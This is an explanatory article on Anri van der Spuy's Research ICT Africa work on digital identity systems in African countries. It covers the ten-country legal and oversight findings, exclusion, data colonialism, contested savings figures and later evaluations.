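# Anri van der Spuy's work at Research ICT Africa on digital identity, data governance and AI readiness in African states

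## Who Anri van der Spuy is and what she has written for Research ICT Africa

Anri van der Spuy is a South African lawyer and researcher who studies how African governments adopt and regulate digital technology. She has published much of her work through Research ICT Africa (RIA), a Cape Town think tank on digital policy, regulation and governance in Africa. Her main comparative work there is a 2021 study of national digital identity systems in ten African countries, written with three co-authors. The study is relevant to whether a state has the laws, oversight bodies and infrastructure to run large data systems without harming the people whose data it holds, a question governments also face when they plan for artificial intelligence (AI).

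She holds a law degree, an honours degree in journalism and a master's in media, democracy and development from Stellenbosch University, and a master's in media and communications governance from the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE's *Anri Van der Spuy*, a profile from her years as a doctoral student, also lists her as an admitted attorney with expertise in media law. Before the doctorate she managed RIA's Africa Digital Policy Project as a senior researcher. She stayed on as a doctoral fellow while she wrote her thesis on the risks of digital development projects in Africa, and finished it in 2023. In February 2025 her byline on Daily Maverick's *SA’s digital IDs* (2025), an opinion piece about South Africa's planned digital ID, listed her as a senior research associate.

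She has also worked outside RIA, consulting for UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the World Bank and the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's forum on internet policy. Before the identity study, she had worked on national assessments, writing UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators (2019), a framework for assessing how the internet is developing in a country, with David Souter. Her current LSE profile, *Anri van der Spuy*, lists her as an independent consultant, a visiting fellow at LSE and still a senior associate of RIA. She also advises DataCipation, a programme of the African Union Commission and the German government on digital transformation and data governance, and is co-writing a paper on the AU Data Policy Framework, the African Union's non-binding guidance on data policy for its member states. Because she advises a programme of the institution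 that makes continental data policy, she writes about that policy with close knowledge of the process and some stake in it.

### Research ICT Africa

According to DataFirst's *Research ICT Africa*, an entry in a University of Cape Town data archive, RIA does public-interest research on the digital economy and society, and its stated aim is to give policymakers the evidence for flexible regulation. Its current programmes cover data policy, AI, information integrity, economic indicators, training for regulators and digital public infrastructure (the shared identity, payment and data exchange systems that other services run on).

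Much of its evidence comes from After Access, a series of household surveys that ask people whether and how they use digital services. Research ICT Africa's *Reinterpreting risk at the Data for Policy conference* (2025) describes them as some of the few nationally representative data of this kind in Africa. Such surveys can show how many people actually use the internet, which network coverage figures don't measure. One title in Research ICT Africa's index of publications reports low internet penetration in Lesotho despite 90% 3G coverage.

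RIA has no formal power over any government and works through written submissions, presentations and technical help. It has sent submissions to South Africa's communications department on a proposed data and cloud policy and to the country's Competition Commission on the digital economy, and it has briefed a parliamentary committee on misinformation in the 2024 election. Alison Gillwald, its executive director, gave the African Union Commission technical assistance on the AU Data Policy Framework. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, set up, funded van der Spuy's main study. Van der Spuy, Bhandari and colleagues (2021) acknowledge its support for the whole project in *Towards the Evaluation of Socio-Digital ID Ecosystems in Africa*.

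### Her publications, and those of her colleagues

Van der Spuy's RIA work began with cybersecurity. In October 2018 she published a policy brief on cybersecurity cooperation in Mauritius. Africa Portal's *Anri van der Spuy*, an index of her writing from 2018 to 2021, lists her as the only author, but her LSE profile lists Brown, Calandro and Oolun as co-authors. She and Oolun had written a related brief on cybersecurity collaboration in Africa for a conference in Maputo the month before. In 2019 she wrote two short features, one on Uber and one on children's safety online, and in 2021 she returned to children's digital rights.

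The pandemic led her to write about personal data. In April 2020 she, Gillwald, Andrew Rens and Gabriella Razzano wrote an article for The Conversation on whether South Africans had enough protection when the authorities used mobile phone data to fight the coronavirus. The same four wrote a chapter on contact tracing for the 2020 book *Data Justice and Covid-19*.

Digital identity came next, and here authorship needs the most care. RIA ran the ten-country project jointly with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation. Van der Spuy introduced it in June 2021 in a series of articles on Africa Portal, and in November she published the comparative report with Vrinda Bhandari, Shruti Trikanad and Yesha Tshering Paul. Beneath that report lie ten country case studies, which she reviewed but did not write. Their authors were:

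- Ghana: Teki Akuetteh Falconer and Smith Oduro-Marfo
- Kenya: Grace Mutung'u
- Lesotho: Nthabiseng Pule
- Mozambique: Polly Gaster and Iazalde Martins
- Nigeria: Babatunde Okunoye
- Rwanda: Elvis Mbembe Binda
- South Africa: Gabriella Razzano
- Tanzania: Patricia Boshe
- Uganda: Neema Iyer
- Zimbabwe: Nhlanhla Ngwenya

A fact about Ugandan procurement, for example, therefore usually comes from Iyer's research, while the comparison across countries is by van der Spuy and her three co-authors. Razzano (2021), in *AI4D*, is easy to mistake for van der Spuy's work because it covers AI together with digital and biometric identity and was written for the same think tank in the same year.

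In December 2021 van der Spuy and Pablo Agüera Reneses published a study of who took part in the Internet Governance Forum between 2006 and 2020. Her later RIA work is mostly about risk. In 2024 she wrote a framework for judging digital development projects with Jamie Fuller, Gillwald and Araba Sey. In 2025 she and a colleague extended the idea to data-driven climate projects such as smart electricity grids, and she wrote the opinion piece on South Africa's digital ID with Fuller and Gillwald.

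The publication lists under her name include no report on a national AI strategy. Research ICT Africa published analyses of the strategies of Kenya, Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia in late 2025, but other researchers wrote them.

### Risk and reward

The cybersecurity briefs, the pandemic chapter and the identity research share the idea that digital systems bring both risks and benefits, and that both are spread unevenly across the population.

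Van der Spuy made the project's case most informally in a blog post in late 2021, when the ten country studies had just come out. She took her theme from an advertisement for a running app, which called risk "the dancing partner of reward". She argued that harm is not inevitable, because people design identity systems and could design them differently. She admitted that the project had started from a "perhaps naïve" assumption that a system built around human rights and safety from the outset could still do good. She contrasted this assumption with the studies' findings, which included colonial histories of registration, opaque deals between states and companies, and public bodies without the capacity or the will to manage what they had bought. She recommended involving the people on the register from the first stage of design. She also wanted African governments to learn from one another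 before they looked to Estonia or India, the usual models.

In her thesis, *Unveiling digital development risks*, Van der Spuy (2023) defines the idea more strictly. A digital development risk is the risk that a project will cause or worsen "uncertain outcome(s) with respect to responsible well-being" (in development studies, roughly, living well but not at other people's expense). She studied digital IDs in Africa and South Africa's contact-tracing apps, using expert interviews and documents. In both cases, the organisations involved tended to avoid saying what the risks were, and so avoided managing them.

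She calls this pattern "organised irresponsibility", a term she borrowed from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck for situations in which many actors help create a danger and none has to answer for it. RIA's 2025 account of her climate research gives the example of a government that promotes a platform advising farmers from satellite and sensor data, while a foreign vendor runs the infrastructure. If biased data lead to bad advice, the government and the vendor can blame each other, and the farmer bears the loss. Van der Spuy calls people in the farmer's position, who were supposed to benefit from development, "risk beneficiaries".

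This also makes risk unequal. People with a good connection, spare documents and time to argue can usually get a wrong record corrected, but people without them often cannot. Researchers use the term digital inequality for both unequal access to technology and unequal ability to benefit from it or avoid its harms.

The thesis's interviews with experts can show how officials, donors and companies treat risk, but not how many people a system has harmed, or how badly. Van der Spuy applies her conclusion about inequality only to places that lack adequate regulation or the capacity to limit harm, so it is not a case against digital systems in general.

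The 2024 framework, presented in Research ICT Africa's *Debugging development*, goes further and counts unexpected benefits as risks too. *Debugging development* concedes that most people in the field use "risk" to mean harm, and defends the wider sense partly from everyday speech and from the word's Arabic and Latin roots. Those arguments are weak, but Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, provides a better one. It cut some of the country's poorest people off from food rations and also helped to deliver Covid-19 vaccines, so an assessment of only harms or only benefits would have misjudged it. Promoters of a project could use the wider definition to hide its dangers behind a list of benefits. *Debugging development* answers that the two need not be given equal weight, and that guarding against threats probably deserves more money than pursuing extra gains.

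It then assesses both against human rights, counting an outcome as harmful if it sets a right back and beneficial if it protects or advances one. This allows projects in very different countries to be compared by the same standard. Some cases are still hard, because the same register can advance one person's rights and set back another's.

### Why an identity database tests a state

A foundational digital ID is a general-purpose national identity system that a state keeps wholly or partly in digital form. Banks, clinics, tax offices and phone companies can all rely on it, unlike an ID for one service, such as a voter card. Many such systems store biometric data, meaning body measurements such as fingerprints or iris scans that a machine uses to recognise a person. Citing African Union figures, van der Spuy and colleagues reported in 2021 that almost 85% of African countries had national ID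 systems with an electronic database behind them, and that more than 70% collected biometric data.

Digital ID is attractive partly because many Africans have no legal identification. The same report put their number at about 500 million, and a person without papers may be unable to vote, receive aid or get medical care. Van der Spuy (2021), in *Introducing the ‘Digital ID Dispatches from Africa’ series*, noted that digital IDs had become popular because they were relatively easy, cheap and convenient compared with paper systems. She was concerned about who may see the data and for what purpose, whether people can refuse to register, and whether a system built for one use ends up being used for others.

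Those are questions of data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data. An identity database raises nearly all of them. It aims to cover everyone, so the state cannot limit its mistakes to a small group of volunteers. Once a clinic or a bank demands the ID, people have no real choice about registering, even if the law calls it voluntary. They also cannot change a fingerprint after a leak, as they could a password. And because many agencies and companies want access, somebody has to decide which of them may read which parts of a record, check that they comply, and give people with wrong records somewhere to complain.

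Much of that work falls to a data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law on personal data. Setting up the authority is harder than passing the law. In late 2021, van der Spuy noted, Lesotho had data protection rules but had yet to set up the regulator they required. A government that holds little data can go without a regulator for years, but from the day a national register starts operating, people with a complaint have nowhere to take it.

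AI readiness is the extent to which a state has the policies, institutions, infrastructure, data and skills to use and govern AI. Research on identity systems is relevant to it because AI systems that use personal data need the same laws and regulators. Different assessments measure readiness differently. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) used a twelve-point rubric to score twenty African countries on matters such as funding, legal grounding and monitoring. Over half had published or drafted a national AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it. A study of identity systems examines whether the rules around an existing data system work. It provides much less information about computing power or technical skills, which a country could lack even if it governed its identity register well.

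## What the study of digital identity in ten African countries found

Most of the ten countries had a law authorising their national ID system. Few had effective limits on what officials and companies could do with the data, or an independent body to enforce them. Van der Spuy and colleagues found this pattern in countries with very different histories and levels of internet access.

### How the researchers tested the systems

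RIA chose the countries for their differences. South Africa had comparatively high internet use and ID coverage, Lesotho and Tanzania had low internet use but higher ID coverage, and Mozambique had low levels of both. The local researchers who wrote the case studies came from fields including telecoms policy, administrative law and journalism, and only some had worked on digital identity before. RIA and CIS, its Indian partner, trained them in two workshops, met them every fortnight and reviewed their drafts in mid-2021.

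All of them worked through the same questions. CIS had drawn these up to assess India's Aadhaar system and had since tried them on others, including Estonia's. Omidyar Network, which paid for the African study, had supported the framework too. Bhandari, Trikanad and Sinha, in *Governing ID*, put the questions into three groups:

- Rule of law tests (six questions). One is whether a validly enacted law backs the project. To pass, the law must come from the legislature, people must be able to obtain it and foresee its effects, and it must be precise enough to limit officials' discretion.
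- Rights tests (five questions). One is whether the system's intrusions on privacy are necessary and proportionate to its aim, which includes asking whether a less intrusive method would work equally well.
- Risk tests (four questions). One is whether the government assessed the possible harms, including exclusion and discrimination, before it decided how to use the ID.

Bhandari and colleagues accept that a state may be able to justify a more invasive ID if many of its people depend on benefits and the middlemen who deliver them are often corrupt. The same ID would be harder to defend in a state without those problems.

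### Gaps in law and oversight

Seven of the ten countries had a law supporting a digital ID system: Ghana, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Rwanda's law covered the national ID but not its digital uses. Zimbabwe had no general law on digital ID, although medical insurers and the compilers of the voters' roll used digital ID. The legal basis for Kenya's scheme, Huduma Namba, consisted of an executive order, an amendment to an older law and two sets of regulations. The government wrote the regulations after a court stopped the scheme until the country had an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework", as quoted in Open Government Partnership's *An Evaluation Framework for Digital ID*.

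Van der Spuy and colleagues found no well-implemented and effective data protection law in Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda, Mozambique, Nigeria or Zimbabwe. Uganda did have a data protection law, so its problem was presumably enforcement. Lesotho had a law that most of its people could not read, because it existed only in English and about 90% of the population speaks Sesotho. Anyone who wanted a copy had to buy it on paper in the capital.

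Vague wording gave ministers and agencies wide discretion. Ugandan agencies could use the register for "related purposes", and the health ministry relied on this when it announced that only people with national IDs could get Covid-19 vaccines. It backed down after a public outcry. Lesotho's identity act allowed any use permitted under "any other law", so the government could find new uses for the data without going back to parliament.

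The agencies that ran identity systems were often also responsible for overseeing them. Rwanda's identification agency both ran the database and regulated it. In Lesotho, one department enrolled people, stored their data and decided which outsiders could see it. Citizens had few ways to seek redress. Nigeria's identity act gave them no remedy if someone broke it, and Tanzanian law protected officials from prosecution for mishandling data. In Uganda, people could be fined or imprisoned for failing to report an error in their own record.

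Governments had also done little to prepare for failure. Nigeria's identity commission assessed privacy risks before its project began, but left out the risk of exclusion. Kenya's government admitted in court that it had not done a risk assessment. No country's ID law included a plan for system breakdowns, although Lesotho had already had two. Its identity services stopped in 2018 because the contractor that ran the platform had not been paid, and again in 2019 over unpaid fees.

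### Companies, contracts and connections

Companies could access some identity data in almost every country. Tanzania's ID authority charged companies and public bodies 500 shillings (about 22 US cents) for each person they looked up, and its revenue reportedly grew by 177%. It had signed 45 data-sharing agreements without publishing the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether a company could read the whole register or only confirm an identity. A parliamentary report found that the authority had given access to at least 41 companies and 26 public institutions without the required documents. In Rwanda, banks and phone companies used the database under agreements with the regulator, although the ID law did not expressly provide for private use. Mozambique was an exception because companies did not generally use its civil registration system.

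The Tanzanian evidence is worrying mainly because of the secrecy and the missing paperwork, since a bank can check a customer's identity without misusing data.

Contracts with technology suppliers were also hard to examine. Corruption allegations over procurement had repeatedly disrupted Nigeria's ID projects, and Zimbabwe's government had disclosed little about a facial recognition programme with a Chinese company. The Ugandan example is weaker evidence about identity systems because it concerns a Russian company's contract to put GPS trackers in vehicles, though the contract might later affect the ID system.

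Many of the digital identity systems were only partly digital. Even in South Africa, which had the highest internet use of the ten countries, only about 54% of people used the internet. Unreliable electricity interrupted enrolment and identity checks in many of the countries. Neema Iyer described Uganda's system as digital at its core but mostly analogue at the edges.

The study provides little evidence about skills. None of the framework's questions covers them, and nobody tested or counted the engineers, registration staff or regulators in the ten countries. But in Nigeria a contractor had failed to pass on technical knowledge to public officials, and RIA's earlier household surveys had linked low internet use partly to people's lack of digital skills. A regulator may be weak because it lacks trained staff, money or political support, and the study cannot show which.

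### South Africa, test by test

Razzano's *Digital Identity in South Africa* examined a system with better legal protection than most of the others. The Department of Home Affairs keeps a national population register, and a separate system stores fingerprints and other biometric data. In July 2013 the department began replacing the old green identity books with smart cards, expecting to finish in six or seven years, but it was still replacing them in 2021.

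The system passes the first rule-of-law test because the Identification Act of 1997 gives the department authority to collect the data. The act's stated aim is only to keep a population register and issue identity documents. A draft policy from 2020 went much further, presenting digital identity as a foundation for trade and the digital economy.

The act is weaker on who may use the data. The department's director-general can release information from the register if it is needed to protect a right, is in the public interest or will help compile a voters' roll. The director-general has no duty to publish these decisions. The act also has no safeguard against mission creep, the gradual spread of a system to uses nobody originally approved.

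A newer law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), passed in 2013, addresses many of these gaps. It limits data collection to what is needed for a stated purpose and requires organisations to tell people about breaches. It also created an Information Regulator, where people can complain without going to court. However, organisations did not have to comply fully until July 2021, the month the researchers finished their case studies. In its own draft policy, the department admitted to "dumping the department's data on other government systems", contrary to POPIA.

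The identity number itself is a problem under the rights tests because its 13 digits reveal the holder's date of birth, sex and citizenship status to anyone who sees it. The department has proposed random numbers instead. Registration at birth also depended on the parents' status, which left out some children of non-citizens and abandoned children. This exclusion matters because over 17 million people in the country relied on social grants and needed a digital identity to collect them. Everyone must apply for an ID at 16. A person who ignores a written request to do so can face up to 12 months in prison, though Razzano found no sign that the authorities often used this power.

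South Africa did well mostly because of its rules, which nobody had yet tested. Its results were weakest on the risk tests. There was little sign that the government had used risk assessments to design the system, though it had tried to limit fraud by its own staff by making officials identify themselves by fingerprint when they registered births and IDs. POPIA sets stricter rules for sensitive data such as biometrics and children's information, and its regulations require impact assessments, but the Information Regulator had not made clear what these should cover. Razzano also doubted whether public bodies had the capacity to comply with POPIA.

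### How an ID requirement excludes people

An ID system can shut people out even if no official intends it to. This can happen when a clinic or phone company starts to accept only that ID, and some people cannot get one or prove that theirs is genuine.

Nigeria and Uganda wrote ID requirements into law. In Ghana, Lesotho, Rwanda and Tanzania, the ID became compulsory in practice. In Tanzania, a minister's order was enough to let a provider turn away anyone without one.

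Many people fail at the first step, registration, because they lack the required documents. Zimbabweans need a birth certificate, and an estimated 300,000 people in the Matabeleland provinces had no identity documents because their parents died in the Gukurahundi, the massacres of opposition supporters after independence. Some clinics also withheld birth records until mothers paid their bills. Parents whose baby was born at home had to bring witnesses to the registration centre and often pay for their travel, food and lodging. In other countries, nationality was the barrier. Ghana gave its citizens a free card but charged non-citizens 120 US dollars, and Lesotho effectively gave refugees no way to get an ID.

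Others fail biometric checks. Age and manual work wear down fingerprints, and Ugandans call people without readable prints *Njola*. A speaker at a parliamentary hearing described officials who told an old man to go away, find surgical spirit and clean his thumb. Better scanners would help, but Bhandari and colleagues point out that biometric matching works on probabilities, so it will always wrongly reject some people. A government that makes the scan compulsory without providing another way to prove identity accepts those errors. In Uganda, a woman without an ID could not get sexual or reproductive healthcare.

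A few governments had tried to limit the damage. Tanzania collected other biometric data from people whose usual markers did not work, and Ghana's officials visited communities to register them. Patricia Boshe, who wrote the Tanzanian case study, identified fear of exclusion as a strong reason to sign up. High enrolment is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system, but it doesn't prove that they resent it either. Razzano argues that people the state has long ignored may reasonably care more about being visible to it than about privacy.

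### Data colonialism

Van der Spuy and colleagues place these findings in a history that goes back to colonial governments in Africa, which used registration to control people. Kenya's *kipande* system made African men carry identity papers in a metal container around the neck, and its records misclassified some clans and left out others. Grace Mutung'u described the country's digital ID as new wine in old skins, because the government had added technology without fixing the underlying registration law.

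The report then raises the possibility of a new "data colonialism", a term from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose 2019 book *The Costs of Connection* compares collecting personal data for profit with the historical seizure of land and resources. Van der Spuy (2020) had already applied the idea to South Africa in *Towards a different kind of #DataMustFall*, at a time when campaigners there wanted cheaper mobile data. She argued that lower prices alone would not bring equality, because poor people who came online could also become targets for profiling. Countries in the global South would supply the raw data, and companies in places such as the United States and China would take most of the profit. The concern in the identity study is that partnerships with foreign companies could let them profit from fingerprints and civil records in the same way.

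The colonial origins of these registers are well documented, but the evidence for data colonialism is thin. The report presents it as a question and acknowledges that the country researchers had not really examined it. It gives no figures for what foreign companies earned from African identity data. Tanzania's own ID authority is the clearest case of anyone making money from a register.

### What ten case studies can support

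The study is strongest on specific points of law that a reader can check, such as whether Nigeria's identity act provided a remedy or whether Rwanda's agency regulated itself. RIA picked very different countries, so the repeated gaps are unlikely to come from one colonial legal tradition or one level of internet access.

The study's findings cannot be used to rank the ten countries or to estimate how common a problem is across Africa. According to the report, the countries are not directly comparable. The study also included partly digitised systems. *Digital public infrastructure across Africa* (Klaaren, 2026) describes a global tracker with a stricter definition, which records only Ghana and Uganda, among these ten, as having digital identity systems. South Africa is excluded because it meets only three of the tracker's four conditions.

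RIA and CIS reviewed the case studies but did not check their findings, and some claims should be read with caution. The South African study repeats an estimate that 15 million people are "essentially stateless" because they lack identity documents. That would be about a quarter of the population, yet the comparative report describes ID coverage there as near universal. A person without papers may also still have a nationality. The comparative report also states that all the country researchers found the privacy violations disproportionate to the benefits. Razzano criticised the identity number on these grounds but did not conclude this about the system as a whole.

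A larger problem is that the project's method did not fully match its aim, which was to help answer whether digital IDs widen Africans' choices or deepen inequality. Its framework assumes that digital systems bring greater privacy risks, and most of its questions concern laws and safeguards. The researchers did not survey users to find out how many gained or lost access to services, so they could not weigh the harms against the efficiency gains that supporters expect. Two of the framework's three authors, Bhandari and Trikanad, also co-wrote the comparison, although the project was partly meant to test whether the framework suited African conditions.

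### Changes since 2021

Research ICT Africa's *Bio ID evaluation tool* describes the results as a snapshot, and parts of it are now out of date. Four of the six countries that lacked an effective data protection law have since passed one. Rwanda published its law in October 2021, too late for the case study to cover it in depth. Zimbabwe followed that December, Tanzania in 2022 and Nigeria in 2023. Lesotho went years without a regulator, which is a reason not to assume that these laws work.

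Courts have intervened too. Soon after the Kenyan case study was finished, the High Court ordered the government to assess the data protection risks of Huduma Namba before processing any data or issuing cards. In January 2024 a South African court ruled against the Department of Home Affairs for blocking people's IDs without a fair procedure. Klaaren notes that in many of the blocked-ID cases a person's own registration depended on whether the department could authenticate a parent, so blocking a parent's record could also harm their child.

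Uganda's system has grown considerably. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Digital ID governance*, more than 80% of women and 82% of men now hold a national ID, and the country's data exchange connects 146 public and private bodies. Responsibility for governing the system is still split among several regulators and public authorities.

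## Whether safeguards must come before digital identity systems

Supporters and critics of rapid digitisation agree that people suffer when they cannot prove who they are, but disagree about how long a government should keep people waiting for an ID while it writes laws, sets up regulators and assesses risks. Van der Spuy wants the safeguards early, though she does not oppose digital ID.

### The case for moving quickly

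Delaying digital identity systems prolongs the difficulties of people who have no ID. About 470 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no official identification, more than half of the world total, according to the World Bank's *The importance of ID access in three charts*. The Bank surveyed randomly selected adults in 36 countries in the region in 2021 and 2022 and found that, on average, 78% of those old enough to have an ID had one. In 13 countries, fewer than 70% did. In Tanzania, 57% of adults without an ID could not buy a SIM card for that reason. In six countries, including Benin, Liberia and Mali, more than 30% of adults without an ID said that lacking one kept them from using financial services.

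A fast roll-out also makes financial sense. A national ID saves money partly by replacing older systems, such as separate voter cards, but a government has to keep paying for both until nearly everyone has the new ID. The World Bank's *Public Sector Savings and Revenue from Identification Systems* (2018) cites an Asian Development Bank report which found that systems covering less than half the population are of limited use, and that the benefits begin at about 80%.

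Malawi is the best example of a fast rollout. In *Malawi's Journey Towards Transformation*, Malik (2020) describes the project he led there for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). In 2017, teams with 2,000 solar-powered kits registered 9.1 million people in 180 days, in a country mostly without electricity. The project cost $52 million. Malik skipped the pilot because, in his experience, pilots drag on in search of perfection and delay the main project. UNDP's *A journey of innovation and inclusivity* (2024) reports that 99% of people aged 16 and over had a digital ID by 2024. The World Bank's *Transforming lives in Benin* (2026) makes a similar case for Benin's "C'est Moi" card, which has reached more than 7.7 million people.

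However, Malawi already had a registration law, in force since August 2015, and Malik answered about 50 questions from opposition politicians, some of whom feared that the government would use the ID to rig elections.

The African Union's argument is largely about trade. Its digital transformation strategy for 2020 to 2030 treats digital ID as critical to the African Continental Free Trade Area, because traders and travellers need IDs that other countries can check. ECDPM, a European think tank, reports that regional blocs are already piloting such systems, and that African governments mostly built their biometric databases before they had strong data protection and cybersecurity laws. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa Report on Digital ID* calls for digital ID to be tied to tax and security agencies so that countries get its full benefits. Critics would say this invites mission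 creep.

### Where the savings figures come from

Supporters of digital identity systems often cite savings of about $7 million a year in Uganda and $44 million in Malawi, but these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Both appear in the World Bank's 2018 report, and Van der Spuy, Fuller and Gillwald repeated them in a February 2025 Daily Maverick article as evidence of "compelling efficiency gains".

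In Uganda, officials compared the biometric records of 307,916 public employees with the national ID database between September 2016 and June 2017. They could not verify 4,664 of them and took them off the payroll, which saved about $6.9 million in less than a year. Slides by the World Bank's Robert Palacios soon described this as $7 million "per year", which assumes that all 4,664 were fake and would otherwise have stayed on the payroll. But when the World Bank reported the saving, officials had found irreconcilable information for only 2,477 and were still investigating the others. Some had not registered for a national ID, or had different names in the two databases. The pay of a real employee with a misspelt name would therefore have counted as a saving until it was restored.

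The Malawian figure was a forecast. The electoral commission had spent $44 million on voter cards in 2014, and the Bank assumed that it would have spent about the same in 2019 without the national ID. The Bank later stated, in an article on ID access, that Malawi had saved the money. UNDP's *Final Evaluation of the National Registration and Identification System (NRIS)* puts the election savings at $7 million, about a sixth of the forecast, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. It also reports savings of $27 million a year in subsidy programmes. If that is right, Malawi could recover the cost of registration in about two years, which is a better argument for the system than the election forecast. UNDP helped run the project, so it has an interest in the result.

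The 2018 report acknowledged these weaknesses. Its figures typically came from government reports, some with opaque calculations, and it left out systems that had saved little because its purpose was to estimate the upper limit of savings. Omidyar Network, which paid for van der Spuy's 2021 study, also helps fund the World Bank initiative that produced the 2018 report.

Later estimates for Uganda vary widely, and researchers evidently disagree about what to count. The Independent's *Government saved USD 51 million from use of national IDs* reports total savings of $51 million against a cost of $56 million, so the system had not yet paid for itself. It puts payroll savings at $12 million in the first year, almost double the World Bank's figure. The ResilientAfrica Network, which surveyed 2,892 adults in all 15 of Uganda's statistical regions, reported savings of about $10.2 million from linking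 to the ID database. Makerere University School of Public Health's *Uganda's National ID Delivers $1.35 for Every $1 Invested* reports a more favourable result.

Some of these savings may not require a national ID. The World Bank's report describes how Nigeria found about 60,000 fictitious employees by collecting civil servants' fingerprints and other biometric data for a separate payroll system. Ghana removed 35,000 from one agency's payroll using the fingerprint checks in a payment system.

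South Africa provides stronger evidence for a shared national system. Its electoral commission registers voters from their national IDs, and between 1999 and 2014 the cost of elections per voter fell by 9% in real terms, while it rose by 167% in the average sub-Saharan country. The Bank credits the ID system with only part of the difference. The best-designed study it cites is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Households' income from a public works scheme rose by 24% after the state introduced biometric payment cards, although government spending on the scheme did not change. But the researchers could not separate the effect of the biometric checks from that of a new payment route with fewer middlemen.

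### What the 2021 report recommends

van der Spuy and colleagues accept that digital ID can bring real benefits if governments regulate it well, keep an offline alternative and involve the people it is most likely to exclude. They want governments to introduce digital systems in phases and always provide another option for when the power or the internet fails. Kenya did something like this in its 2013 elections, when officials checked some voters by hand after electronic checks failed. Several of the country researchers also advised against making the ID compulsory.

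The report's other recommendations are addressed to particular groups:

- **Policymakers** should pass data protection and cybersecurity laws, translate them into local languages and ratify the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. They should set up one independent regulator for data protection and another for identity management, and give people a public way to complain about exclusion. Before sharing identity data with companies, they should assess the risks to human rights. They should publish the terms of each agreement, including the fees, and require yearly outside audits that go to parliament.
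- **Engineers** should collect only the data a system needs, design for places without reliable electricity, and document their work well enough for others to maintain it.
- **Companies** should disclose their agreements with the state and write internal rules that protect customers' privacy.
- **Donors** should work with local partners, find out what the intended beneficiaries need, and stop importing "international best practice" without checking that it fits. Babatunde Okunoye, who wrote the Nigerian case study, adds that donors who promote digital ID should also fund the civil society groups that scrutinise it.
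- **Civil society groups** should monitor the regulators' independence. Those that work on poverty and social justice should join forces with those that work on digital rights.

Most of this is sensible, but the report's list has no order of priority and no costs. A government with a handful of specialist lawyers cannot do all of it before launch, so it needs to know where to start. The largest missing cost is that of the offline alternative. Much of the saving in Malawi was supposed to come from abolishing a second system, but van der Spuy and her co-authors want governments to keep one running. This would protect people who would otherwise lose access, but governments would give up some of the savings. That may well be worth it, but supporters of digital ID are entitled to ask how much it costs.

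### Mauritius, contact tracing and South Africa's planned ID

Van der Spuy's 2018 brief, *Collaborative Cybersecurity: the Mauritius case*, was about cooperation, and the 2021 report recommends cooperation between governments, companies, engineers and civil society. But cooperation can also lead to what she later called organised irresponsibility, so it protects people only if somebody has a clear duty to answer for failures.

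The 2020 work on contact tracing is a harder test of her position, because a government in a pandemic cannot wait years for a regulator. South Africa's authorities turned to mobile phone data before organisations had to comply fully with the country's data protection law. An emergency can justify starting before every safeguard is ready, but it hardly excuses the silence about risks that van der Spuy described in her thesis, since stating the risks takes far less time than setting up a regulator.

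In February 2025, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised South Africans a new digital identity system. Van der Spuy, Fuller and Gillwald responded in Daily Maverick that the government had revealed little about its design. They wanted to know what data the system would collect, from whom, and how the state and its vendors would use that data. They warned against "technology theatre", or using impressive technology to distract from policy problems. Their most relevant example came from South Africa, where the social security agency introduced online biometric checks for grants in 2024 and technical barriers wrongly cut off hundreds of very poor people.

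Yet the three authors were fairly optimistic about the law. They credited South Africa with strong constitutional protections, a highly regarded Information Regulator and "the makings of adequate guardrails". In 2021, Razzano had been more doubtful about whether public bodies could comply with data protection law. The grant checks failed even though South Africa already had the law and the regulator, which supports her caution.

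### Fifteen tests in ten more countries

A larger set of evidence appeared in December 2025, when *Biometric Digital-ID in Africa* (Sesan and Roberts, 2025) brought together studies of ten countries that RIA had not covered: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia, Malawi, Namibia, Senegal and Tunisia. Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network applied the same 15 tests that RIA and its Indian partner had used in 2021. Roberts described the same results in a March 2026 article for The Conversation, *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa*.

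The table shows how many of the ten countries passed some of the tests.

| Test | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid law supports the system | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| People can seek redress | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Those who run or use the system are accountable | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Oversight prevents mission creep | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The state assessed the risks | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The state can restrict high-risk uses | 1 | 1 | 8 |
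| Safeguards prevent exclusion | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Botswana did best, passing ten of the 15 tests, but it failed the one on exclusion. Only Ethiopia even partly passed that test. A government could therefore have most of the laws critics ask for and still exclude people.

The grades should be read with some caution. Egypt passed on accountability, although the study's summary lists it among the countries without independent oversight. Senegal failed on redress, although the study credits its data protection authority with handling complaints and issuing sanctions. The DRC passed six tests, including the one on access to data, but according to Roberts it still has no digital ID system, so at least some grades must describe laws on paper. The study is also not fully independent of the 2021 report. Shruti Trikanad, who co-wrote that report, advised the team, and Grace Mutung'u wrote a country study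 for each project. Still, the agreement between the two projects shows that the gaps extend to French- and Arabic-speaking countries.

### Whether digitisation reduces exclusion

Much of the World Bank's evidence on exclusion can support either side. For example, the rules barred Tanzanians without an ID from buying a SIM card. Giving them an ID would solve the problem, and so would accepting another document.

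In the Bank's surveys, adults without an ID most often said that they lacked the supporting documents, such as a birth certificate, and digitising a register does little about that. Distance and cost also mattered. Malawi made progress on these problems with methods that don't depend on biometrics. It took portable kits to each district, used a points system to decide who was a citizen, and asked village heads to confirm that nobody had been left out.

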